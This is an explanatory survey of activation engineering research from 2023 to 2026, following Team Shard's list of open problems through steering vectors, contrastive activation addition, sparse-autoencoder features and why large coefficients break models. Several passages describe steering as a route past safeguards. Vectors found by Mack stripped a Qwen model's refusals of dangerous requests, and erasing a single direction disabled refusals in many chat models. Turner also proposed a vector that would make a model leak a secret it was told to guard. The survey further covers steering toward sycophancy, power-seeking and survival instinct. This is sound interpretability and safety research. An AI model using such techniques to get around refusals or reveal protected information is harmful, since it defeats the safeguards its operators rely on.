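# Team Shard's 2023 open problems in activation engineering, and what came of them

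## The steering-vector result of May 2023 and the problem list of July 2023

Activation engineering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes for each input. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which are set during training, and prompting changes the input. Activation engineering leaves both unchanged and adds a vector to the activations partway through the computation, so the rest of the computation uses the altered activations.

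Alex Turner and a few collaborators coined the phrase "activation engineering" in May 2023, when they showed that the difference between a model's activations on two one-word prompts could be used to turn its hateful sentence into an affectionate one. In July they posted a list of open problems for anyone who wanted to extend the method. Turner, who was a research scientist at Google DeepMind by that November, leads Team Shard, a group in MATS, a training programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. The group is named after shard theory, which Turner and Quintin Pope developed in 2022. According to the theory, people and trained networks act on many small goals, called shards, and the situation determines which of them are active. This gave the team a reason to look at activations. A network's activations represent its situation, so if the situation determines which goals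 are active, editing the activations should change which goals the network acts on.

They first tried this on a network with 3.7 million parameters that moved a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. The work appeared in two posts in March 2023, according to *Activation Engineering*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject. Turner's group ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, took the difference between the two sets of activations, and subtracted this "cheese vector" in later runs. The mouse then moved as if the cheese were not there. Oddly, adding the vector did very little. Adding a "top-right vector" drew the mouse to the top-right corner, while subtracting it had little effect. Both vectors also worked in new mazes, and both worked in the same run. After seeing the cheese vector work on only a few mazes, Turner wrote down a 60% chance that the technique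 would be a big deal for language models.

### Adding "Love" and subtracting "Hate"

The team's language model was GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was already dated in 2023. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of 1,600 numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each of the model's 48 layers reads this vector and adds its result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can also add a vector to the stream halfway through the layers. Such a vector has the same form as a layer's result, and every later layer reads it along with the rest of the stream.

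Activation addition, or ActAdd, exploits this. Run the model on the word "Love" and store the residual stream just before layer 6. Do the same with "Hate". Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, position by position, and multiply the difference by a coefficient, in this case 5. The product is the steering vector. Now start an ordinary run on "I hate you because", pause before layer 6, add the steering vector at the front of the prompt, and let the remaining layers finish. With $h_6$ for the residual stream just before layer 6, the change is

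$$h_6(\text{prompt}) \;\to\; h_6(\text{prompt}) + 5\,\big[h_6(\text{Love}) - h_6(\text{Hate})\big].$$

Left alone, GPT-2-XL continued the sentence with "you're a coward". With the steering vector it continued with "you're a wonderful person".

GPT-2-XL's tokenizer splits "Hate" into two tokens, "H" and "ate", so the team padded "Love" with a space to make the lengths match. The steering vector therefore changes only two positions, those of "I" and "hate", and affects later words through attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier positions. When the team added a wedding vector at the end of a prompt instead of the front, the completions mentioned weddings slightly more often but stopped making sense, perhaps because the model had no unaltered positions left in which to recover. Subtracting "Hate" also mattered, since adding "Love" alone, with a coefficient of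 10, produced rather unloving text.

Subramani and colleagues had already steered the smallest GPT-2 with added vectors in 2022, and they coined the term "steering vector". They found each vector by optimisation, adjusting it until the model produced a chosen sentence. ActAdd needs only two short runs of the model and a subtraction, and the team spent only a few minutes finding each vector. Nobody trained GPT-2-XL to accept sums of its own intermediate states, so ActAdd's success suggests that something like a consistent "love" direction was already in the model.

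### What the tests showed in May 2023

Striking completions are easy to cherry-pick, so the team also measured perplexity, a standard gauge of how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to pick evenly among 20 tokens. A good wedding vector should lower perplexity on text about weddings and leave it alone elsewhere. If it raises perplexity on other text, the vector is damaging the model.

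The team had GPT-4 write about trends in the wedding industry and in shipping, split the results into sentences, and scored each sentence with and without a vector made from " weddings" minus a space. They repeated this for all 48 places where they could add the vector. Before layer 9, the vector made the shipping sentences noticeably harder to predict. Between layers 10 and 17, it made the wedding sentences easier to predict without making the shipping sentences harder. At layer 16, with a coefficient of 1, perplexity on wedding text fell to 0.875 of its normal value, and on unrelated text it stayed at 0.994. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each text instead gave ratios of 0.890 on wedding text and 1.132 on unrelated text.

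That last comparison is good evidence that a steering vector differs from an extra word in the prompt. It is very weak evidence on whether steering beats prompting, since nobody who wanted wedding talk would write such a prompt, as the team admitted. Another limitation is that perplexity measures how well the steered model predicts other people's sentences, and a model can do that well while writing poor sentences of its own.

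Two smaller checks tested simpler explanations. Adding a random vector of the same size as "Anger" minus "Calm" left the completions about as coherent as before and no angrier, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. The team also tried adding only the raw word embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" (the model's vectors for the words before any layer has run) at layer 20. The text did not become visibly angrier, so the first 20 layers had evidently put something into the steering vector that the raw embeddings lacked.

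The team was open about the method's failures and about how it had chosen its examples. Most were the best of three attempts, and the opening one was the best of thirty. At layer 16, coefficients above 3 began to harm the wedding-steered model's predictions, and several of the featured examples used larger ones. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked but the lower-case version did not, and a difference in size could not explain why. A wedding vector at a coefficient of 100 ruined the output, yet an anger vector at 2,000 left it fluent, and nobody knew why. The team spent an hour looking for a vector that would make the model speak French and did not find one, though a reader later did.

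In the most instructive failure, the team tried to make GPT-2-XL follow the word "goose" with "aaaahhhh". They built a vector from a sentence giving that instruction and added it to a passage about the birds in New York's parks. A model following the rule would have written normally until a goose came up, but GPT-2-XL produced garbled text about dying. Steering could push some of a vector's content into the output whatever the prompt, but it could not install a conditional rule. This is a serious limit for safety, because much of what people want from a safe model is conditional, such as refusing some requests and answering others.

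Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) then wrote up the method in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. Later versions of the paper cover other model families, including OPT and LLaMA-3.

### High hopes and loose ends

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, called the result the "most impressive concrete achievement in alignment" he had seen, and said that it lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by around 1%. He argued that the team had shown fine-grained control over a wide range of outputs by working on the model's internals, whereas ordinary training treats the model as a black box. Within two weeks he had come to find reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, more impressive for what it gets systems to do, though he still thought steering had opened the more promising directions. He also doubted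 that anyone could add a "be nice" vector to a vastly more capable system and expect better consequences.

Turner was unsure whether steering would allow only "superficial stylistic edits" or, in the optimistic case, could switch a model's priorities on and off while it runs. For the optimistic case to hold, he thought, a model's weights must already contain the machinery for, say, being helpful. Some direction in activation space must engage that machinery without disturbing much else, and some pair of prompts must differ mainly along that direction. Turner accepted that steering therefore cannot fully replace training, because it can only use what training has put there. Finding the right pair of prompts seemed to him the hard part. He gave 65% odds that a competent team could, within eight months, find an "I can't keep secrets" vector that would make a model reveal a secret it had instructions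 to guard.

Much of the later problem list appears in these first exchanges. In a footnote, the team named four things they had not yet tried: averaging steering vectors to reduce noise, optimising them to interfere less with the rest of the model, confining them to particular attention heads (the units that make up a layer's attention component), and extracting directions by singular value decomposition, which is closely related to principal component analysis. The list included all of these except optimisation. Kwa added several questions, three of which went onto the list almost word for word, under his name. One that did not was whether the effect of a complicated prompt breaks down into steering vectors from simpler prompts.

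### The list

Turner and his collaborators published *Open Problems in Activation Engineering* on 24 July 2023. Monte MacDiarmid, who had run many of the May experiments, was missing from the byline at first through an oversight, which the team corrected. The post is only a few paragraphs long. It opens with the May result and with inference-time intervention, a similar method from another group that had just doubled a model's score on a test of truthfulness, and then picks out three problems:

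- Decompose the residual stream over a batch of inputs, for instance with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Do those directions mean anything when used for steering?
- Take a known circuit, meaning a small set of a model's components that together carry out some task, and steer at its nodes. Does this teach anything about the circuit, or about steering?
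- By what mechanism does a steering vector with too large a coefficient break the model? This one is Kwa's.

The rest is on a linked Coda page, also titled *Open Problems in Activation Engineering*, under Alice Rigg's account. The podcast interview *Applications w/ Alice Rigg* introduces her as a researcher from Ottawa who leads weekly reading groups and works in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network compute. Three of the items on the page carry Kwa's name. The other 26 have no stated author and may not all be Rigg's ideas, although she kept the page. The 29 items fall into six groups.

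| Group | Subject | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First experiments by hand | 1.0–1.6 | Make the model switch to pirate speech (1.1); find additions that work across many inputs and prevent harmful behaviour (1.3) |
| 2 | Better ways to find directions | 2.1–2.5 | Average many prompts (2.1); principal components (2.3) |
| 3 | Cost to the model's abilities | 3.1–3.2 | Compare scores on questions from capability datasets (3.1) |
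| 4 | Datasets and measures | 4.1–4.3 | Find a better yardstick than counting wedding words (4.3) |
| 5 | Several additions at once, and smaller targets | 5.1–5.4 | Steer at several layers (5.2); steer the nodes of a known circuit (5.3) |
| 6 | Steering as a tool for interpretability | 6.1–6.8 | Find the heads behind the wedding effect (6.1); explain why large coefficients break the model (6.6) |

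Item 2.5, a proposal to take steering directions from autoencoders, has the strongest endorsement on the page, "unbelievably high value". Autoencoders here are small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few recurring features.

The list is uneven as a research agenda. Team Shard acknowledged this in the introduction, saying that the plan was to "throw a million darts" and see what stuck. Only some of the 29 items could ever have an answer. Item 6.6 is a proper scientific question, but item 4.2 is a task, to collect everyone's steering ideas in a spreadsheet, and item 1.0 is an invitation to think of a behaviour that would be fun to observe.

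Each of those items gets one of four verdicts. An item has panned out if work published up to December 2026 answers it favourably, whether or not the researchers had seen the list. It has partly panned out if the favourable answer holds only for some models, behaviours or settings. It has stalled if people tried it and then dropped it, or if something simpler worked better. The last verdict is "no published attempt found", which doesn't mean that nobody tried. The July post invited readers to coordinate projects on a Slack server, and a brief failed experiment there would have left no paper.

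## Finding better directions: averages, principal components and learned features, 2023 to 2025

A steering vector made from a single pair of prompts can be unreliable. "Anger" minus "Calm", for example, stopped working when the prompts were in lowercase. The five items in the second group of *Open Problems in Activation Engineering* propose ways to find steering vectors that depend less on happening to choose a pair that works.

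### Averaging over many examples

In item 2.1, Team Shard asked whether a direction averaged over many prompts "ever" works. A reader had already given an example in a comment under the May post. The reader took three random sentences from Wikipedia, matched them phrase by phrase with French translations, and made hybrids that started in English and switched to French partway through. The reader then subtracted the activations of the all-English sentence from those of each hybrid and summed the results to make a steering vector. When this vector was added to the activations of the smallest GPT-2, the model switched from a passage about a mayor of Detroit to something that looked like French. The French was terrible, but the model did no better when continuing a French text.

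Turner tried the same vector in GPT-2-XL, where it switched the language quickly at layer 20 but only scrambled the text at layer 6. He also noticed that the sum had 56 terms and would swamp the prompt's activations at those positions. The reader's result might therefore have come more from overwriting the prompt than from steering.

Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, turned averaging into a recipe that others could reuse. They worked on the chat versions of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta that newer ones have long since replaced. Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, uses hundreds of contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in the property to be steered. Each pair here is a multiple-choice question written out twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once in the letter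 of the other answer. One question, for example, proposes to replace the model's core goal, and the two answers accept and object. The steering vector for layer $L$ is the average difference:

$$v_L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \big[a_L(p,c^+) - a_L(p,c^-)\big]$$

Here $a_L(p,c)$ is the residual stream at layer $L$, at the position of the answer letter $c$ that follows question $p$. Both halves of a pair contain the same question, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the question's contribution. The letter's contribution remains because the two halves have different letters, and the team found that activations always clustered by whether the letter was A or B. Averaging across pairs cancels this effect only if A shows the behaviour about as often as B does. The average then keeps what the behaviour-showing answers have in common.

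To steer, the team added the vector at every position after the user's prompt, usually with a coefficient of 1 or −1. Layer 15 gave the strongest effects. They built vectors for seven behaviours:

- sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user at the expense of the truth
- hallucination
- corrigibility, or willingness to accept changes to one's goals
- power-seeking
- survival instinct
- myopia, a preference for immediate reward
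- coordination with other AIs

Although the vectors came from single letters, they changed free-form answers even more than multiple-choice ones. Anthropic's Claude 2 rated the free-form answers for every behaviour except hallucination. In all six cases, adding the vector made the behaviour more common, and subtracting the vector made it less common.

Alex Turner's post on the paper gives the figures for sycophancy in the 7-billion-parameter model, before and after fine-tuning on the same questions:

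| Share of answers rated sycophantic | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned towards sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Not fine-tuned | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned against sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

Fine-tuning taught the model to pick the intended letter on more than 95% of new questions, but raised sycophancy in free-form answers by only 4.5 points. The vector raised it by 14. Turner's explanation is that once a model gives almost all its probability to the intended letter, it can learn nothing more from that question through fine-tuning, whereas the activations after "A" and after "B" still differ in informative ways. The comparison rather favors the vector, because someone who wanted a less sycophantic chatbot would fine-tune it on whole answers, not single letters. Turner warned that the unusually large effect of combining the two methods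 was a single data point.

Hallucination was harder to reduce. In the smaller model, subtracting the vector with a coefficient of 2.5 cut false answers but also made the model refuse a few more legitimate questions. The results in the 13-billion-parameter model followed no clear pattern.

CAA came out of MATS. The paper lists MATS as an affiliation for Rimsky, Gabrieli and Julian Schulz, and acknowledges the MATS team's support. According to Turner's post, Rimsky had the idea of using a dataset of contrast pairs, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic mentored her. Turner supervised Gabrieli and Schulz and organised the writing. The paper doesn't cite the July list, though one of its authors had helped publish that list. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing. Newer work cites it under Rimsky's present name, Nina Panickssery.

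Some properties, such as being a fantasy story, have no obvious opposite to subtract. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) subtracted the average over general text instead. A model's activations share a large offset from zero, so an average over fantasy stories consists mostly of that offset. When the team converted GPT-2-XL's averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports into the words they made most likely, all three gave the same list, which included "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After the team subtracted the general average, the fantasy vector gave "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

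Mean-centring also improved vectors that trigger a task, such as naming a country's capital. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, average accuracy on six such tasks rose from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15, although centring did not help at every layer.

Item 2.1 was only about whether averaging ever works, and it does. Averaging soon became the usual way to make a steering vector, although contrastive activation addition (CAA), which uses averaging, was unreliable on some behaviours and inputs in later tests.

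### Truthfulness, other traits and machine-written examples

In item 2.4, Team Shard proposed applying the method of *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) to other kinds of harmful behaviour. The method works on individual attention heads, so the item's description of it as averaging over the residual stream just before truthful and untruthful text is not quite right. Li, Patel and colleagues took the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, and paired each with true and false answers, making 5,918 question-answer pairs. For every head in LLaMA-7B, they trained a small linear classifier, called a probe, to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's output at the last token. Many probes did no better than chance, and the best was 83.3% accurate.

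They then intervened only on the heads whose probes did best. For each of those heads, the change at every generated token is

$$z_h \;\to\; z_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h,$$

where $z_h$ is the head's output, $\theta_h$ is the truthful direction, $\sigma_h$ is how widely the head's outputs normally vary along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The team compared two main choices for $\theta_h$, the direction the probe had learned and the line from the average false activation to the average true one. The plain difference of averages steered better. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

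TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model can score well by declining to answer. Li and colleagues therefore also scored how informative the answers were. They found that strengthening the intervention toward truthfulness made the model less helpful. The intervention also raised scores on three other benchmarks, but by less.

CAA extended the idea to its seven behaviours and partly addressed item 2.2, the suggestion to have a larger model write more examples. Rimsky and colleagues took some of their questions from an existing Anthropic dataset and had Claude 2 and GPT-4 write the rest.

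Anthropic's persona vectors method, published in August 2025, automates nearly all the work of finding a direction. The user supplies the name of a trait and a short description. Claude writes pairs of instructions, one telling a model to show the trait and the other telling it not to. It also writes questions likely to bring out the trait and a rubric for scoring the answers. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and another model scores the answers. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations over the two sets of answers.

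The researchers concentrated on three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate) in two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Adding a trait's vector raised the model's score for that trait on questions not used to make the vector. The researchers could also predict how strongly a trait would appear from how far the activations lay along its vector before the model began to answer. Shifts along the vector during fine-tuning predicted how the model's character would change.

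After fine-tuning had instilled the trait, subtracting the vector weakened it but also reduced the model's general ability somewhat. Adding the vector during fine-tuning did less damage and largely kept the model from picking up the trait, probably because the vector already supplies the shift that training would otherwise produce, so the weights change less. A model assigned all these scores, and the researchers checked its scoring against human judgements.

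Item 2.2 has succeeded, since a language model can now write the whole dataset from one description. Item 2.4 has partly succeeded. The recipe works for many traits besides truthfulness, but not for every behaviour in every model, as the larger Llama's hallucination results showed.

### Principal components

Item 2.3, the first of the three problems in the July post, is to steer with the principal components of the residual stream over a batch of inputs. It also suggests changing the batch to see how the components change. The idea is attractive because nobody would have to decide in advance what to look for.

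Three months later Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, made principal components a standard tool for steering, but they applied them to the differences between contrast pairs instead. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field that grew out of their paper, describes two steps. Researchers first feed a model contrasting inputs to locate a concept, and then alter the activations to control it. Someone has therefore already picked the concept before the components are computed, and the first component is just another way to summarise the differences.

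It is usually close to the average, too. Suppose each difference is $d_i = m + \varepsilon_i$, with a shared part $m$ and noise $\varepsilon_i$ that averages to zero and has covariance $\Sigma$. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^{\top} \approx m m^{\top} + \Sigma.$$

If $m$ is large compared with the noise, the direction along which this matrix is largest is nearly that of $m$, the vector that CAA computes, provided the analyst doesn't subtract the mean difference first. Rimsky and colleagues chose the average partly because earlier work on sentiment had found that the two methods give similar vectors.

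Principal components of activations over ordinary text follow whatever varies most in the batch, and there is no particular reason for that to be a behaviour anyone wants to steer. The nearest thing to a test came later in 2023, when Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues swapped parts of a small model's activations between two versions of a sentence. They needed fewer features from a sparse autoencoder than principal components to change the prediction by the same amount. This result counts against principal components, but the experiment covered one narrow task and did not steer free text. The verdict for item 2.3 as written is "no published attempt found". Researchers went straight to contrast pairs, which gave them the direction they wanted with less guesswork.

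### Searching without a target

The hope behind item 2.3, finding directions without naming a behaviour first, came back in a form that the list had not foreseen. In early 2024 Andrew Mack, a MATS researcher with Turner as his mentor, published *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024). His method trains a vector at an early layer to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. Let $\theta$ be the vector, and $z_{i,t}(\theta)$ the later layer's activation for prompt $i$ at position $t$ when $\theta$ is added. The objective is

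$$\max_{\|\theta\| = R}\; \sum_i \Big(\sum_t \big\| z_{i,t}(\theta) - z_{i,t}(0) \big\|^{p}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

A larger $p$ concentrates the change on a few positions. The exponent $q$ affects only how several prompts are weighted relative to each other, and Mack often used just one prompt. $R$, the fixed length of the vector, matters most. If $R$ is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. In most of Mack's examples, some values in between kept the text fluent but changed it in kind. Different random starting points can lead to different vectors, and requiring each new vector to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the earlier ones adds variety.

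It is surprising that the vectors mean anything, because the objective contains nothing about meaning. Mack's explanation is that networks largely absorb random disturbances. Random vectors of the same length as his trained ones did little more than reword the model's answer. A short vector that causes a large change in later layers therefore probably points in a direction those layers use.

In one experiment, Mack trained 32 vectors on a single dangerous request that the 14-billion-parameter chat model Qwen would normally refuse. Most only changed the wording of the refusal. Two made the model treat the request as part of a fantasy game, and two removed the refusal altogether, including for other dangerous requests. In a smaller Qwen model, a vector trained on one arithmetic problem made the model work step by step and raised its accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%. Someone still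 has to read the outputs to learn what each vector does, and the method failed to find some of the subtler backdoors, which are behaviours deliberately planted in a model.

A second MATS project under Turner, in summer 2024, raised doubts about what such a vector represents. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* starts from one of Mack's vectors, which made a small Qwen chat model answer any request in Python. The researcher then trained new vectors one at a time to produce the same activations at layer 16, requiring each to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 such vectors can exist. Roughly the first 800 still made the model write code.

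If several hundred orthogonal directions all produce code, finding one of them is weak evidence of which direction the model uses when it writes code. The researcher suggests two explanations. The model may store common concepts redundantly, although 800 copies seems excessive to the researcher. Or most of the vectors may be artefacts, unnatural inputs that happen to push the later layers into the right state. The vectors' size favours the second explanation. The original vector had a length of 7, the new ones were much longer, and those the researcher shortened to 7 stopped working. But the vectors also worked on other prompts, and the same procedure found far fewer vectors for a "reply as an alien" behaviour, which is odd if it can easily produce artefacts.

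Turner asked whether the vectors could be combined. Averaging the first 20 gave an ordinary refusal with no code. The average's short length could explain this, because the average of 20 orthogonal vectors of equal length is less than a quarter as long as each of them, and shortening alone was enough to stop the vectors working. The contrast with CAA is still useful, because averaging helps when the examples share a direction, and these vectors were constructed to be orthogonal.

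Other researchers found in 2024 that erasing a single direction largely stopped many chat models from refusing harmful requests. This is much better evidence that the models normally use that direction than an effect from adding it would be.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Item 2.5, the one with "unbelievably high value", proposes to let a sparse autoencoder (SAE) find the directions. For each activation $x$, the SAE finds strengths $f_j$ such that

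$$x \approx b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j,$$

where $b$ is a constant, the $d_j$ are the features, directions that together make up the SAE's learned dictionary, and nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token. Many features turn out to correspond to something recognisable, such as anger or plural nouns. The item asks whether these directions are "usually effective" for steering. One of the first replies to the July post came from a group already working on such dictionaries, who reported that a feature for curse words could make text more aggressive.

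In 2024, Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team revisited the original GPT-2-XL vectors in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. They used an SAE with 131,072 features, about 60 of them active on a typical token, and ran it on the activations behind the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector. The strongest feature clearly represented anger, although it made up only 16% of the total feature strength on the token examined. At every level of damage to the model's general predictions, adding this feature alone produced more completions with angry words than adding the full vector.

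The results were less tidy for the wedding vector, which was made by subtracting "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly". The SAE split it into features for weddings, for "talk", for plurals, for words ending in "-ly", and for the spaces that padded the shorter prompt. A vector rebuilt from only the features that made sense to the researchers was much worse than the original. Some features from the subtracted sentence mattered a great deal, and the researchers could not explain why. However, removing just the two features for padding spaces from the original vector improved it. Conmy and Nanda had a low opinion of their SAE, most of whose features never became active, so a better SAE might have produced better results.

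The best-known demonstration came in May 2024, when Anthropic let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude" for a day. Anthropic had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main commercial models, and found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden Gate Claude was a version of the model with that feature held far above its normal maximum. It brought almost any conversation round to the bridge and sometimes described itself as the bridge. This showed that SAE steering works on a large commercial model. It was also an easy case, because the bridge is a concrete topic, like weddings, and had an obvious feature, though the SAE supplied a better direction to steer with.

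Choosing the feature is the difficult part. Adding a feature's direction can also activate other, unwanted features. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a late 2024 MATS project by Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, used an SAE to measure how steering vectors affect all the other features, then computed vectors that raise the target feature with as few side effects as possible. Over a range of tasks, these vectors balanced steering and coherence better than CAA or the raw feature directions did.

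Early in 2025, SAE features ranked well below simpler methods on a large benchmark called AxBench. Later that year, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov argued that this was partly because researchers had chosen features by the wrong criterion. People usually label a feature by the text that activates it, but a feature that reliably detects a topic in the input may do little to bring that topic into the output. The three researchers instead scored features by their effect on the output and discarded the low scorers, which made SAE steering two to three times as effective and roughly competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. By 2026 other groups were choosing features by comparing their activity on texts with and without the desired property, which brought contrast pairs back into a method meant to replace them.

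Item 2.5 has proved partly right. SAE features can steer well, sometimes better than the vectors they came from, but they are not "usually effective" unless someone first selects them for their effect on the output.

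## Why strong steering breaks a model, and which parts carry the effect, 2023 to 2026

Steering requires choosing a coefficient as well as a direction. In item 1.5 of *Open Problems in Activation Engineering*, Team Shard asked why some large coefficients are "safe" while others damage the output, and whether small ones are useful. Kwa's item 6.6 concerns how the damage happens. Both items go back to a puzzle from May 2023. GPT-2-XL stayed fluent with "Anger" minus "Calm" at a coefficient of 2,000, but a wedding vector at only 100 in the same layer made it produce phrases like "I don't know what i n the being of it".

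### What layer normalisation does to a huge vector

The attention and feed-forward parts of each GPT-2-XL layer do not read the residual stream directly. They read a normalised copy. For a stream vector $h$ with $d$ entries, the normalised copy is

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = g \odot \frac{h - \bar h}{\sigma(h)} + b,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of the entries, $\sigma(h)$ is their standard deviation, and $g$ and $b$ are fixed by training. Before $g$ and $b$ come in, the copy always has length $\sqrt{d}$, which is 40 in GPT-2-XL. Doubling the whole stream therefore changes nothing that the layer reads, and a steering vector matters only in proportion to what was already there.

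At a coefficient of 1, "Anger" minus "Calm" is roughly as long as the stream it joins. At 10, the coefficient in the team's main anger example, it is about ten times as long. If the stream has length $r$, and the two vectors don't partly cancel, the steering vector's share of what the next layer reads is about

$$\frac{10r}{10r + r} = \frac{10}{11} \approx 91\%.$$

The share is 99% at 100 and above 99.9% at 2,000, so going from 100 to 2,000 makes very little difference to the next layer.

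Ulisse Mini, a member of the May 2023 team, explained that each remaining layer computes its result from the normalised copy of the stream. The result therefore has an ordinary size however large the stream has become, and adding it to a huge stream changes almost nothing. Attention also uses the normalised copy, so later words receive the vector's direction at a normal size, not 2,000 times that size. Turner's team similarly held that a coefficient of 2,000 means only that the vector makes up nearly all of the stream at the positions where it was added.

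This explains how a model can keep working at a steering strength of 2,000, but not why the wedding vector failed at 100. A plausible reason is that the wedding vector covered more of its prompt. "Anger" minus "Calm" changed two positions at the start of a three-sentence prompt about a dead dog and a refused raise. The wedding vector came from sentences of up to seven words, and the team added it to "I went up to my friend and said", so it overwrote most of the prompt. The model predicts poorly at overwritten positions. When the team added a shorter wedding vector at the last word of that prompt, the most likely next words after "said" included "party" and "photographer".

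The anger text that stayed fluent wasn't noticeably angry, either; it complained about the stress of being denied a job. Perhaps the model stayed fluent because it largely ignored the two overwritten positions and relied on the others. This is a guess, because there is only one example of each kind and the two vectors also differ in direction.

### Steering every position

Many later methods add the same vector at every position, which leaves the model no untouched words to fall back on. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved what very large coefficients do in that case. Let $v$ be the steering vector, $\alpha$ the coefficient, and $R(\alpha)$ everything else that the steered layers contribute. Because each layer normalises its input, $R(\alpha)$ stays bounded while $\alpha v$ grows. With $W$ for the matrix that turns the final stream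 into a score for each possible next token, the scores approach

$$\mathrm{LN}\big(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big)\,W^{\top} \;\to\; \mathrm{LN}(v)\,W^{\top}.$$

The prompt's contribution $h$ has disappeared, so the model makes the same prediction whatever the user wrote. That prediction is the steering vector converted into words. At a coefficient of 200, the most likely next words under a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The proof assumes a nonzero vector at every position, so it doesn't apply to ActAdd, which changes only the first few positions. This fits the idea that it matters how many positions are steered.

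The three researchers also studied ordinary coefficients, in eleven models with between a few million and several billion parameters. For each of 12 concepts, they built a vector from 500 machine-written texts that showed the concept and 500 that did not. They then measured the models' prediction loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on a million tokens of web text. The loss followed a U shape around zero and levelled off at very large coefficients. Their theory gives its rise near zero as

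$$\Delta \mathrm{loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} V \alpha^2,$$

where $V$ measures how unevenly the vector favours some next tokens over others. Since there is no term in $\alpha$ alone, steering costs something in either direction, but halving a small coefficient cuts the cost to a quarter. Small coefficients are therefore cheap, which goes some way towards answering item 1.5. The 2023 wedding vector seemed to cost nothing at all on unrelated text, but GPT-4 had written that text, and the formula concerns text like the model's training data.

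The theory also predicts that most tokens become likelier as the coefficient rises, reach a peak and then fade. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak first. The useful range of coefficients comes after these early peaks, once the concept is prominent but before a few words crowd out everything else. The peaks differ between prompts, so no single coefficient suits every prompt. These predictions come from a toy model in which every concept is a separate set of words and each prompt contains only one concept. The real models mostly behaved as predicted, although in some cases punctuation took over the output instead of words about the concept.

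### Leaving the model's normal range

As steering gets stronger, models usually break well before the prompt stops affecting the calculation. Several papers from 2026 trace the damage to activations that the later layers never received in training. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves part of this, showing that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a real prompt could produce. But this is equally true of gentle steering that works, so leaving the set of real activations can't by itself break a model. How far the activations stray must matter too. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a model's ability declines as its activations move away from their usual region.

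*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) gives better evidence that some of the damage comes from activations the model wouldn't normally produce, and not from the concept itself. It describes a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, trained on a language model's activations. The researchers steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with SAE features, then ran each steered activation through the later part of the diffusion process. This moved the activation closer to normal ones while keeping most of its meaning. The text was then more fluent at the same strength of the concept.

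Another approach is to keep activations in their normal range from the start. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) did this by steering along a curved path fitted to ordinary activations. The outputs stayed close to those the model produces without intervention, while straight-line steering moved them far away.

### Length and direction

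Adding a vector to the stream both turns it and lengthens it. *Angular Steering* (2025) introduced a method that only turns it, and benchmark scores mostly held up. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, then tested whether keeping the length fixed is really the best choice. They replaced each stream vector, of length $r$, with

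$$y = \beta r\,\big(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\;u\big),$$

where $s$ is the concept's direction and $u$ is the part of the original direction at right angles to it, both scaled to length 1. The number $\gamma$ sets how closely the result points along the concept, and $\beta$ sets how much longer or shorter it becomes. With $\beta = 1$, the change is a pure rotation.

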